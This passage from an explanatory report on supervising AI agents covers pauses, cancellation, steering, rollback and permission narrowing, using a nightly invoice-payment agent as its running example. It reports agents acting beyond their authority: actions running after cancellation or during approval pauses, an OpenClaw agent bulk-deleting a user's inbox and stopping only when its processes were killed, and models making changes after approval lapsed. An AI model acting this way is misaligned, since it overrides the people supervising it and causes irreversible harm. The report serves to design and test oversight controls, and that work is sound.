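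Other toolkits have similar rules. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps don't run again, but a step interrupted midway starts over, so its side effects must be safe to repeat. In Eino, the repeated step receives its original input only if the developer has saved it, according to CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint Manual*.

Agent frameworks don't always resume runs as documented. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run won't repeat completed work, but in version 1.15.2 it did. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated recorded work after a crash but not after an approval pause. A third framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

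Khan also found that one approval can trigger several payments. Suppose the head of accounts payable clicks "approve" twice on a slow connection, and a different server handles each click. Khan tested LangGraph by having several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, all of them performed the approved action. The same thing happened in all ten attempts with two separate machines. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before it starts, and only the first claim succeeds.

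### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company saves its response to the first request with a given key and, if the key arrives again, returns that response without acting twice. An agent can then safely repeat a payment request with the same key if the connection breaks or it re-runs a step.

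The protection depends on who creates the key and when. A key such as "payment for invoice 4471" stays the same however often the step runs. If the step generates a new random key each time it starts, the service treats a repeat as a separate payment. *Stop Means Stop* discusses a third option, computing the key from the request's contents. This works when the software repeats exactly the same request, but if the agent's model rewrites the request and words the payment reference differently, the key changes.

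Keys also expire, and http.dev's *idempotency key* reports that Stripe deletes them after 24 hours. If the agent sends a payment request on Friday night, loses the connection, and stays paused until Monday, the service may treat a repeat request with the same key as new. After a pause longer than the key's lifetime, the agent has to check whether the payment exists before repeating the request.

If a request to Stripe ends in a server error, repeating it with the same key returns the saved error. Someone has to confirm that no payment went through before the agent tries again with a new key.

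Many services, including most email systems, don't accept such keys. The UT Austin slides suggest putting a unique marker in whatever the agent creates, then searching for that marker after a restart and creating the item only if it's missing. The invoice agent could put the invoice number in each subject line and search the sent folder for it before emailing again.

### The barrier contract

*Stop Means Stop* asks whether the stop controls in agent frameworks do what their names imply. Khan expresses that expectation in four clauses, called the barrier contract:

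- **B1, approval.** No gated side effect of the run happens between the pause and the person's decision.
- **B2, rejection.** A rejected side effect never happens.
- **B3, resumption.** Each intended side effect happens at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller has seen the run stop, no further side effect of that run takes place.

No framework formally promises all this. Khan infers the contract from the controls' names, vendors' documentation and advice to developers. Khan describes the failures as a mismatch with what people expect and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

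Khan evaluated six open-source frameworks with small programs that needed no AI model. Each program tested one control and logged when its side effect happened. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Action in a parallel branch runs during the pause | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
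|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before the action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards |

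The first failure, which Khan calls the sibling leak, is that an approval request pauses only its own branch, so an action in a parallel branch of the same step still runs. Answering faster can't prevent this, because the action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer.

To find the limits of the problem, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. The gate held back all 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds of work and all 363 actions that came after it on its own branch. But all 577 actions that ran alongside it in the same round still happened during the pause.

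On a literal reading, this failure doesn't always break B1. The clause covers only gated side effects, but the test counts any side effect beside the gate, even one that didn't need approval. A supervisor may well expect "paused" to mean that the whole run has halted, but a framework that lets an ungated email go out is following its rules.

A resumed run can execute work twice because it re-runs steps. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks avoid this by keeping the results of completed work in the saved state, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of its steps.

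Cancellation fails when the framework can't interrupt the running tool. In Python, a framework can interrupt code that regularly hands back control, but not a tool that is busy in a separate worker thread. The caller sees "cancelled" while the thread keeps running and may still send an email. In JavaScript, even code that regularly hands back control kept running. The person who presses cancel usually can't see which kind of tool is running.

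A timeout can fail in the same way if the action succeeds just after the caller is told that time has run out. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of this problem because it doesn't allow its built-in time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan used an external one.

Sturdier infrastructure solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that keeps a journal of completed actions. The journal prevented actions from running twice, but parallel actions still ran during a pause. Cancelled or timed-out actions could also still take effect, as Temporal warns in its documentation. The protocols that connect agents to other services offer little more protection. For example, *Airlock* (2026) notes that under the Model Context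 Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it.

### How often it happens

Khan then tested whether real models produce the kind of plan that causes the sibling leak. In 215 of 1,200 runs on LangGraph, an action happened during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
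| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

The 215 cases were turns in which the model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. In each one, the test program placed the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action did not escape its own approval gate. Khan's results from the random workflows indicate that LangGraph would have held the action if the approval request had been in front of it. The figure therefore measures how often these models request several things at once, in three tasks chosen because they encourage it. It also confirms that LangGraph doesn't hold actions on a branch beside the gate, which the tests without models had already established.

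On tasks that Khan didn't write, models mostly made changes one at a time, though they often looked up several things together. This comes from 431 tool-using turns by GPT-4o and Claude in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. Of these turns, 71 contained a consequential action, and none of those also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns with a consequential action, while Claude never did.

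Whether a model acts in sequence depends heavily on the task, though. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. "Pay this invoice and tell the supplier" is a similar job. These models are no longer the newest, and a habit of acting in sequence can change with the next version, so it is a poor substitute for a control in the software.

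Reports from ordinary users support some of this. Khan found 13 public reports of such failures by July 2026, involving repeated work, failed cancellations or mixed-up approval requests. None described an action running while someone decided whether to approve another. Such cases may be rare, or people who reject a payment may not think to check what else ran in the meantime.

### What maintainers have changed

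LangGraph's maintainers have partly fixed the problem. They merged a partial fix for steps with a single approval request, and in January 2026 they closed three bugs that misdirected answers when several requests were pending. A maintainer also opened an issue about steps that run again when only one of two pending requests has been answered, and in July it was still listed as a possible enhancement. Khan also reported that LangGraph could save its records in the wrong order during a crash and so repeat a side effect. Other developers reproduced this, and three proposed fixes followed.

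Letting parallel branches keep running when one pauses for approval looks more like a design choice than a bug. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user called gui asked LangChain's forum how a failed safety check could stop an agent running beside it. According to the reply, LangGraph deliberately excludes approval pauses from the logic that cancels parallel branches. Raising an ordinary error does cancel them, so developers can stop everything at once, but this ends the run instead of pausing it.

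According to its documentation, Strands Agents, a toolkit outside Khan's study, still executes any tools running at the same time that nobody has interrupted. It also offers a gate that holds the model's whole batch of tool calls until the person answers. Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and a gate suspends only its own branch, a designer can make actions wait for every gate in the step, accept that other branches will act while one waits, or check each action at a central point just before it happens. The Strands batch gate takes the first option, which also delays harmless calls.

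### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's own repair, SoundGate, takes the third option. It is a separate program that every side effect must pass through. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, submits the proposed action with the identity of the run, an idempotency key and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these checks:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action. This covers B4.
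2. If it has already released an action with the same key in that run, it refuses the repeat, as B3 requires.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses, which satisfies B2.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides, as B1 requires.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the wrapper carries it out.

The agent can keep reading and calculating while SoundGate holds an action. None of the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place produced an action during the pause. In a separate trial of 20 customer-service episodes, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each.

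These results hold only if every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions bypass the gate without warning. Khan therefore also tested Linux restrictions that let a tool's process reach only the gate's network address, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. Separate restrictions cover files and communication between programs on the same computer. Finding every tool that can change something is probably the largest part of the work in a real company.

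The verification is unusually thorough for agent software, but the proofs cover only a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision rules. Khan proved that this model satisfies the four properties for any number of runs and actions. Khan then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no differences, which is strong testing but not a proof about the program itself. The work also uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the wrappers, the operating system, the network or the identity of the person clicking "approve".

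SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released, and it doesn't ensure that anyone answers. If it crashes, all side effects stop until someone restarts it. Stopping is the right way to fail for payments, but it could leave an overnight run idle until morning. Khan suggests a timer that automatically rejects an action after a set time, so that the supervisor finds a clear refusal.

### A payment waits while an email goes out

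Suppose the wholesaler has set the gate to hold payments above 10,000 euros. At 2 a.m. the agent reaches a Swedish supplier's invoice for 48,200 kronor and misreads the amount as euros. In a single turn, the model requests two tool calls, one to pay the supplier 48,200 euros and one to send an email saying that 48,200 euros is on its way.

The harness holds the payment and saves the run. Nobody has put an approval gate on emails, so in all five frameworks that have such gates, the email goes out while the payment waits. The bank settles its batch at five without the payment. At eight the head of accounts payable sees both currencies in the approval request, notices the mistake and rejects the payment. The company has lost no money, but the supplier has a written promise of roughly ten times the amount due, and someone has to send a correction.

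If the payment had been correct and the supervisor had approved it, a LangGraph step that sent the email before requesting approval would have sent it again when the run resumed.

SoundGate would prevent the duplicate email if both attempts carried the same key. It wouldn't hold the first email unless the wholesaler had marked emails as needing approval, because it releases anything without that mark. Even then, the supervisor would decide on the payment and the email separately, and could reject the payment but approve the email announcing it. Holding the whole batch, as Strands allows, would stop both the payment and the email until morning.

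The simplest remedy is to make the email depend on the payment. The developer can require any message that announces a payment to include the bank's reference number, and have the harness check that number against the bank's confirmed results. The agent then can't send the message until the supervisor has approved the payment and the bank has accepted the order. Sending the email after the batch has settled is safer, because someone can still withdraw the order before five.

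## Can priorities and goals be changed during a run?

A pause suspends the invoice agent's work but doesn't redirect it. If the head of accounts payable wants the agent to pay a different supplier first, they have to send it a new instruction during the run. Most coding agents now accept messages while they work. They differ in when the model reads the message, and a message alone doesn't change what the agent has already done.

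### When the model reads a new message

A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. It can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the invoice agent's whole night may be a single turn. Agent software handles a message that arrives during a turn in one of three ways:

- **Queueing.** The message waits until the turn ends.
- **Steering.** The harness waits for the running tool calls to finish and then adds the message to the record, so the model reads it before choosing its next action.
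- **Interrupting.** The harness cuts the turn short and the model starts on the message straight away.

A queued message about tonight's payments might therefore reach the model only after it has ordered the last of them.

The defaults below come from Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*, Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* and GitHub's *Steering and queueing*.

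| Product | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Steering | Ctrl+Enter sends without waiting, Esc interrupts |
| Codex (command-line version, May 2026) | Steering, with Enter | Tab queues |
| VS Code chat | Steering | Queueing, or stopping the request and sending |
| Replit Agent | Steering | Queueing, or a stop button |
| Copilot SDK, GitHub's toolkit for developers | Queueing | Steering, or aborting the turn |

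The makers disagree about which default is better. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announces a switch from queueing to steering, so that the agent acts on feedback sooner and runs fewer unnecessary checks. GitHub recommends queueing to developers because it is predictable, and advises them to reserve steering for corrections. Yet GitHub's own command-line agent treats every message sent during work as steering and has no separate queue.

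Steering doesn't take effect immediately. GitHub's toolkit inserts the message just before the next request to the model, so any tool call the model has already chosen runs first. Claude Code waits for all running tool calls to finish. If the invoice agent's model has just requested ten payment orders together, all ten can go out before it reads an instruction to hold them. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which documents a general-purpose agent, likewise warns that steering doesn't interrupt a running tool call.

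Steering also works differently across products. In Claude Code, the agent reads the message and continues the same turn. In VS Code, steering ends the current response after the running tool finishes, and the agent starts on the new message. A Codex app user reported in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* that "steer" behaved like queueing, with the message taking effect only after the turn. This is one person's observation, and steering would look the same as queueing if the turn had no further tool calls.

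Claude Code's two faster keys have side effects. Ctrl+Enter delivers the message at once, but any shell commands or sub-agents the agent is running move to the background and keep going. Esc interrupts the turn, but Claude Code then immediately sends whatever the user had queued, so someone who presses Esc to halt the agent may start it on the next instruction.

Systems also differ in what they do with a steering message that arrives too late. GitHub's toolkit moves it to the front of the queue and starts a new turn with it. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices. That system doesn't start a later turn for an unused instruction, but its agents must acknowledge each instruction after applying or rejecting it. Without an acknowledgement, a supervisor who writes "leave the Swedish invoices until last" can't tell whether the model read it in time.

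### Reordering what is waiting

A supervisor may have two lists to reorder: the messages waiting for the agent, and the work the agent is going through.

VS Code and Replit let the user drag queued messages into a new order. Replit also lets the user edit or delete them, or move one into the active turn with "Steer now". In Claude Code, pressing the up arrow returns the queued messages to the input box, where the user can rearrange the text and queue it again as a single entry. Augment's coding agent lets the user pause the queue. It also pauses the queue automatically after an error, which is sensible when each task builds on the one before.

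Replit's queue advances only while someone has the project editor open on a computer or phone. A user who queues five tasks and closes the editor for the night may find four still waiting in the morning.

To change the order in which the agent handles its invoices, the supervisor usually has to steer it, since dragging messages around doesn't affect that order. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gives the example of a user who asks, partway through a research task, for findings in order of their relevance to decisions. The user includes in the message that no restart is needed, because an agent that is unsure may throw away finished work. Amp similarly advises that "When done, then ..." makes the agent finish first, whereas "Now, ..." redirects it.

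A developer can make reordering more reliable by keeping the list of invoices outside the model, such as in a database that gives each one a priority number. The harness then gives the agent one invoice at a time, and the supervisor only has to change a number to reorder them. This works for reordering separate items, but a change of goal still has to go through the model.

### What a change of instructions costs

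Once the model has read the new instruction, the agent has to work out how much of its earlier work still stands. Zhai and colleagues treat this as choosing a point in the run to return to. Suppose the agent has taken *n* actions when the message arrives, and it returns to the moment just after action *k*. It has to undo or make up for the changes it made after *k*, and it abandons the work it did after *k*. The adaptation cost is the sum of the two:

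*adaptation cost(k) = compensation(k) + abandoned work(k)*

The reversibility classes limit how well an agent can adapt to a new instruction, however capable the model is. A sent email that contradicts the instruction always needs a correction, and if a settled payment contradicts it, the agent can't fully carry it out. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the way to make agents more flexible is to change their tools, by adding ways to cancel actions or by delaying the irreversible ones. The wait before the wholesaler's bank settles its batch is one such delay.

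Their rule is to return to the point just before the earliest conflicting action, counting only compensable and irreversible actions as conflicts. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The work up to a given point fits the new instruction exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
2. Returning to an earlier point never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Returning to an earlier point never reduces the amount of abandoned work.

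Let action *b* be the earliest conflicting action. Returning to any point after *b* leaves the conflict in place, so the first assumption allows the agent to return only to points 0 to *b* − 1. By the other two assumptions, neither cost falls as the agent goes further back, so the latest permitted point, *b* − 1, costs no more than any other.

Zhai and colleagues also claim that every earlier point is strictly worse, which would make the best point unique. But their assumptions allow ties, so they prove only that no other point is better.

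The larger limitation is that the rule ignores exactly reversible actions when looking for conflicts, so it can overlook the most important conflicts. In the kronor example, the wrong payment orders are exactly reversible until five. If the agent issued thirty of them before its first mistaken email, the rule would return the agent to just before that email and leave the thirty orders in the batch.

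The rule can also undo too much, because it reverses everything after the return point, including actions that don't conflict with the new instruction. It picks the single return point that requires the least undoing, but an agent that can withdraw one payment and leave the later ones alone may do better.

The published pseudocode also compensates in forward order, from the oldest action to the newest, which is a problem when actions build on each other. Zhai and colleagues cite as a model sagas, a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987, but sagas compensate in reverse. Suppose the agent changed an invoice from "open" to "approved" and then to "paid". Undoing the newest change first restores "approved" and then "open", whereas undoing the oldest first writes "open" and then "approved", leaving the wrong status in the ledger.

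### Does rolling back beat simply telling the agent?

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. Partway through each job, a message adds, tightens, replaces or cancels a requirement, or changes the priorities. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided among seven methods. A second copy of the model scored each result from 1 to 5.

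| Method | Quality, all changes | Wasted actions per run | Quality, priority changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Return to just before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.22 |
| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 2.93 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 1.07 |

The rule produced about the same quality as a full restart while discarding far fewer actions. For priority changes, ignoring the message led to very poor results, but adding it to the record and carrying on achieved about nine-tenths of the rule's improvement. Steering in current products works much like this. With only about 30 runs per method for each kind of change, the gap between 2.93 and 3.11 could easily be chance.

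The small number of wasted actions is partly due to the test's design. The message always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was rarely more than one action to undo, and the test couldn't reveal the problem with forward order. A supervisor who notices an error after forty payments is in a much worse position. When Zhai and colleagues varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model, the waste rose to 2.10 actions for the messages that arrived latest, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

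Although the rule saved actions, it used more tokens (units of text the model processes) than a restart, about 137,000 per run against 117,000. When the message only added a requirement, the rule had no advantage over carrying on (3.60 against 3.63). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule scored 2.07, below a restart (2.48) and no better than ignoring the message (2.08).

All the tools were simulated, so no real supplier or airline responded to a correction. The same model served as both agent and judge. The experiment supports preserving sound work when restarting would mean redoing a lot, but it gives little reason to prefer this particular rule to a clear message.

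### How well agents take up a change

Agents often acknowledge a new instruction without fully acting on it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench to test this on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. They first counted the actions the agent took on the original request. In the test runs, they waited until the agent had taken 60% of that number, then sent a message that added a detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement.

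Across six models, success rose quickly after the message and levelled off after about ten more actions. When the message added details, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about half the tasks by that point and 55% after thirty actions, while Mistral Large 3 reached only 23%. An agent that hasn't taken up a change within about ten actions probably won't if left alone, so a supervisor can judge roughly when to step in again.

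In one failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a place on the map. The agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the wrong trip. The equivalent at the wholesaler would be an agent that agrees to pay a supplier first but doesn't change the payment list.

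InterruptBench tests an easier case than many real mid-run changes, because its messages didn't invalidate any earlier progress. Its comparison runs never received the missing information, so the results can't separate the difficulty of being interrupted from the difficulty of the tasks.

The six models date from 2025, but newer ones still have trouble with instructions that change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 125 tasks. Each model received the final request either directly or through a conversation in which the user revised and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when it got the request directly and 18.4% after the conversations with the most changes. Each of the eight models solved at least a third of the 125 tasks when asked directly but not after these conversations. Conversation length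 alone doesn't explain the drop. The average score was 0.778 for direct requests, 0.734 for conversations with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 for conversations with changes.

These changes came during a conversation, before the model produced its answer, so the study doesn't measure mid-run steering, but it does suggest how to write a steering message. In a separate test with live tools and one model, the score fell by 0.103 when users left the final request scattered across the conversation, but the loss didn't show when they restated it in full. A supervisor who has changed the instructions several times should therefore send the complete current version. A software-generated summary is a poor substitute, because it can keep an old requirement next to its replacement. Two common methods of condensing the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 without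 condensing. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the score to 0.467.

Agents also struggle with new information that their own sub-agents send during a run. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored each agent on whether it changed what a late report affected, kept what was still valid, avoided forbidden side effects and repeated the necessary checks. Scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1 out of 100. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. All nine completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time than when they arrived together (26.0% against 29.7% on average). These reports came from software, but GitHub tells users that several steering messages in quick succession can also make the work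 worse, and that a major change of direction may justify starting again.

### Updates in the middle of reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before they act or answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) stopped models partway through this reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, inserted a correction to the problem, and let them continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

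A common cause was what they call self-doubt. The model compared the correction with the original problem, decided the correction might be wrong and went back to the old version. Adding a sentence, phrased as the model's own thought, confirming that the user had sent the update removed the performance loss on easier mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming.

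Hurrying a model caused other failures. When told to answer faster, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%. When forced to stop reasoning, they sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long.

The study mainly covers models whose weights are public, because the interfaces of commercial models don't let anyone insert text into their reasoning. It also gave the models no tools. Steering partly avoids the problem by delivering messages between model requests. The results are a reason not to interrupt a model while it is reasoning if the message can wait until the next tool call.

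Some doubt about new instructions is useful for the invoice agent, because a model trained to accept every correction would be more vulnerable to prompt injection. The harness is better suited than the model to identifying who sent a message. In Joshi's design, messages typed by the supervisor are marked with their origin, and the harness treats outside text as data.

### Changing the invoice agent's priorities

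Suppose the wholesaler limits each night's payments to 200,000 euros. By 10:40 p.m. the agent has ordered payments totalling 150,000 euros, with the supervisor's approval where needed. Then a dairy supplier calls to say it will stop deliveries unless it receives 80,000 euros by morning. Paying it would bring the total to 230,000 euros, so at least 30,000 euros of existing orders would have to be removed from the batch.

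| What the agent has done | Class | What the new priority requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mail and matched the invoices | No change | Nothing, since the results are still valid |
| Ordered 30,000 euros for a haulier | Exactly reversible until five | Can stay |
| Emailed the haulier that the money is coming | Compensable | Nothing if the haulier's order stays, a correction if it doesn't |
| Ordered 60,000 euros for a packaging supplier and marked the invoice "scheduled" | Exactly reversible until five | Withdraw the order and restore the ledger entry |
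| Ordered 60,000 euros for several small suppliers | Exactly reversible until five | Can stay |

The best choice is to withdraw the packaging supplier's order. The total, including the dairy payment, would then be 170,000 euros, and nobody would need a correction because the agent hasn't told the supplier anything. Withdrawing the haulier's order would free just enough money but would require an apology.

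The earliest-conflict rule handles this badly. The orders conflict with the new priority only in total, but the rule checks only the email to the haulier, because that is the only compensable action. If the checking model finds the email acceptable, the agent undoes nothing and hits the payment limit. If it finds a conflict, the agent returns to just before the email and sends the haulier a correction saying that no money is coming, but leaves the haulier's earlier order in place, so the haulier would still be paid.

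The supervisor can avoid this with a specific message, but should pause the agent first, because steering wouldn't hold back orders the model has already requested. In the message, the supervisor should name the dairy payment and the order to withdraw, say that all other instructions still apply, and tell the agent not to start over. The correspondence sub-agent needs the same information, or it may promise the packaging supplier money that is no longer in the batch. Before going to bed, the supervisor can check the batch, since the agent's reply shows only that the model has read the message.

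If the dairy supplier calls after five, the bank has already settled the original orders, which use up most of the night's limit. Reprioritising can then put the dairy supplier first only on the following night, unless the supervisor raises the limit or pays by hand.

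## How can an agent's permissions be narrowed while it works?

Unlike a new instruction, narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't depend on the model's compliance. It also lets a supervisor limit a run without stopping it. If the head of accounts payable discovers the kronor error at one in the morning, stopping the agent would also hold up every invoice in euros.

| What the supervisor narrows | Example | What continues |
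|---|---|---|
| Tools | Remove the payment tool | Matching, ledger edits, emails |
| Write access | Make the ledger read-only | The agent can report errors but not correct them |
| Folders, recipients or network addresses | Allow payments only to suppliers who invoice in euros | Payments to those suppliers |
| Spending | Lower the limit to 2,000 euros per payment | Small payments, right or wrong |
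| Life of a credential (the key or token that gives the agent access to a service) | Let access to the bank lapse at 2 a.m. | Everything until 2 a.m., then all work that doesn't need the bank |

Restricting the recipients suits this error best, because it stops wrong payments of any size.

### Telling the agent or enforcing the limit

The supervisor could also tell the agent to make no more foreign payments, but the inbox deletion that Yan recounts shows that such instructions can fail. It happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta and was using an agent called OpenClaw. Willison (2026) reproduces her post, in which she says she couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone. Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old messages in bulk while she asks what it is doing. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes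 her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the director's agent lost her instruction to confirm before acting when the software condensed its record of the work to make room. The instruction existed only as text in that record, but the agent could still delete messages because its access to the mail account hadn't changed. Access that allowed reading but not deleting would have protected the messages even after the instruction was lost.

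Telling an agent about a new limit can work well, though, if the message arrives in time. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without valid authority.

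| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool it could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface rejected some requests on cybersecurity grounds. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because the model had requested the change before the notice could reach it.

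When the outside service itself checked the agent's current authority, no unauthorised change went through. This result was guaranteed, because the service and the scoring used the same rule. Still, with the check in place, the outcome no longer depended on which model was running or when it was told that its authority had changed.

Like SoundGate, a limit in the harness works only for calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent can run shell commands and read a stored bank token, removing its payment tool may not stop it from paying, but a limit at the bank will. To set that limit, the agent needs its own identity at the bank. Practitioners quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving agents separate identities from the people who launch them, so that a company can revoke one agent's access to one resource. If the agent logs in as the head of accounts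 payable, revoking its access also locks that person out.

### Authority along a chain of delegation

The invoice agent gets its permissions from the supervisor and passes some of them to its sub-agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives this a formal treatment based on attenuation, the principle that delegated authority can shrink but never grow. If *K*₀ is the set of permissions held by the person at the start of the chain and *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on are those of each agent down the line, every set must lie within the one before:

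*Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ*

An agent's effective authority is whatever all the sets have in common, counting only permissions that haven't expired:

*K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ*

For the wholesaler's correspondence sub-agent, the sets might be:

- **Supervisor:** *K*₀ = {read invoices, edit ledger, pay, email suppliers, change bank details}
- **Invoice agent, from 10 p.m.:** *K*₁ = {read invoices, edit ledger, pay, email suppliers}
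- **Correspondence sub-agent, from midnight:** *K*₂ = {read invoices, email suppliers}

The sub-agent's effective authority is limited to reading invoices and emailing suppliers. If a fraudster's email persuades it to try changing a supplier's bank details, the attempt fails. The invoice agent can't grant the sub-agent permission to make the change, because it doesn't have that permission itself.

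So far the intersection is the same as *K*₂, and the two differ only when permissions expire. Suppose the invoice agent may email suppliers for four hours, until 2 a.m., and at midnight it passes this permission to the sub-agent for three hours. Tallam's rule allows this because it compares durations, and three hours is less than four. But the sub-agent's copy lasts until 3 a.m. At 2:30 the invoice agent's unexpired set is {read invoices, edit ledger, pay}, so the intersection is {read invoices} and the sub-agent can no longer send email.

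Tallam narrows an agent's authority during a run by adding another step to the agent's chain. Taking email away from the sub-agent at 1 a.m. gives *K*₃ = *K*₂ \ {email suppliers} = {read invoices}. The invoice agent can still email suppliers because its own chain hasn't changed.

Narrowing the invoice agent's chain doesn't affect the sub-agent either. Tallam's chain records the permissions each delegator held when it delegated, so that later gains and losses don't alter the delegation. If the supervisor removes the invoice agent's email permission at 1 a.m., the sub-agent's chain still contains the midnight version of *K*₁, so the sub-agent can keep emailing suppliers until 2 a.m. To stop the emails immediately, the supervisor has to narrow both chains.

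### Six interventions at seven points

In Tallam's architecture, one component, the reasoning plane, decides about each action. Four others carry out the decision in the network, the identity system, the computers on which agents run, and the data stores. To narrow a permission, for example, the identity system issues a short-lived credential that covers less. The reasoning plane can choose among six interventions:

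| Intervention | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The run waits until a condition is resolved | A payment waits while software rechecks the agent's authority |
| Escalate | A person or an agent with more authority decides | A large payment goes to the supervisor |
| Narrow | The run continues with fewer permissions | The agent goes on matching but can't pay |
| Modify | Software rewrites the action before it runs | A code replaces an account number in an email |
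| Defer | The action waits for a condition, with a deadline | A payment waits until 4 a.m. for proof of delivery |
| Roll back | The run returns to a checkpoint, and software compensates for later side effects | Software withdraws an order from the batch |

Pause and defer overlap, since a pause can have a time limit too. Tallam treats an ordinary refusal as a pause without end.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points:

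1. The agent forms a plan.
2. It retrieves information.
3. It selects a tool.
4. It fills in the details of the call.
5. The call takes effect outside the agent.
6. The result comes back.
7. The system seals the audit record.

Once a call has passed the fifth point, only a rollback can help.

Tallam describes an agent that fetches a quarterly report to summarise. When the agent selects the reading tool, the software removes the agent's permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. When the agent fills in the request, the software replaces personal details with codes. The agent still gets its report, and no supervisor has to be available. The wholesaler could use a similar rule to withdraw the payment permission as soon as payments to one supplier far exceed their usual level.

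Tallam argues for the design's four central guarantees, called invariants, but doesn't formally prove them. The tests covered only the core decision software, with a simulated agent and infrastructure. Effective authority matched the intersection in all 5,000 randomly generated chains, and decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. Tallam didn't test the architecture on a live agent benchmark, so its effect on real attacks and real work is unknown. Most agent software also offers less control than the design needs. Tallam says that only the fifth point is universally available and that few systems expose the agent's plan.

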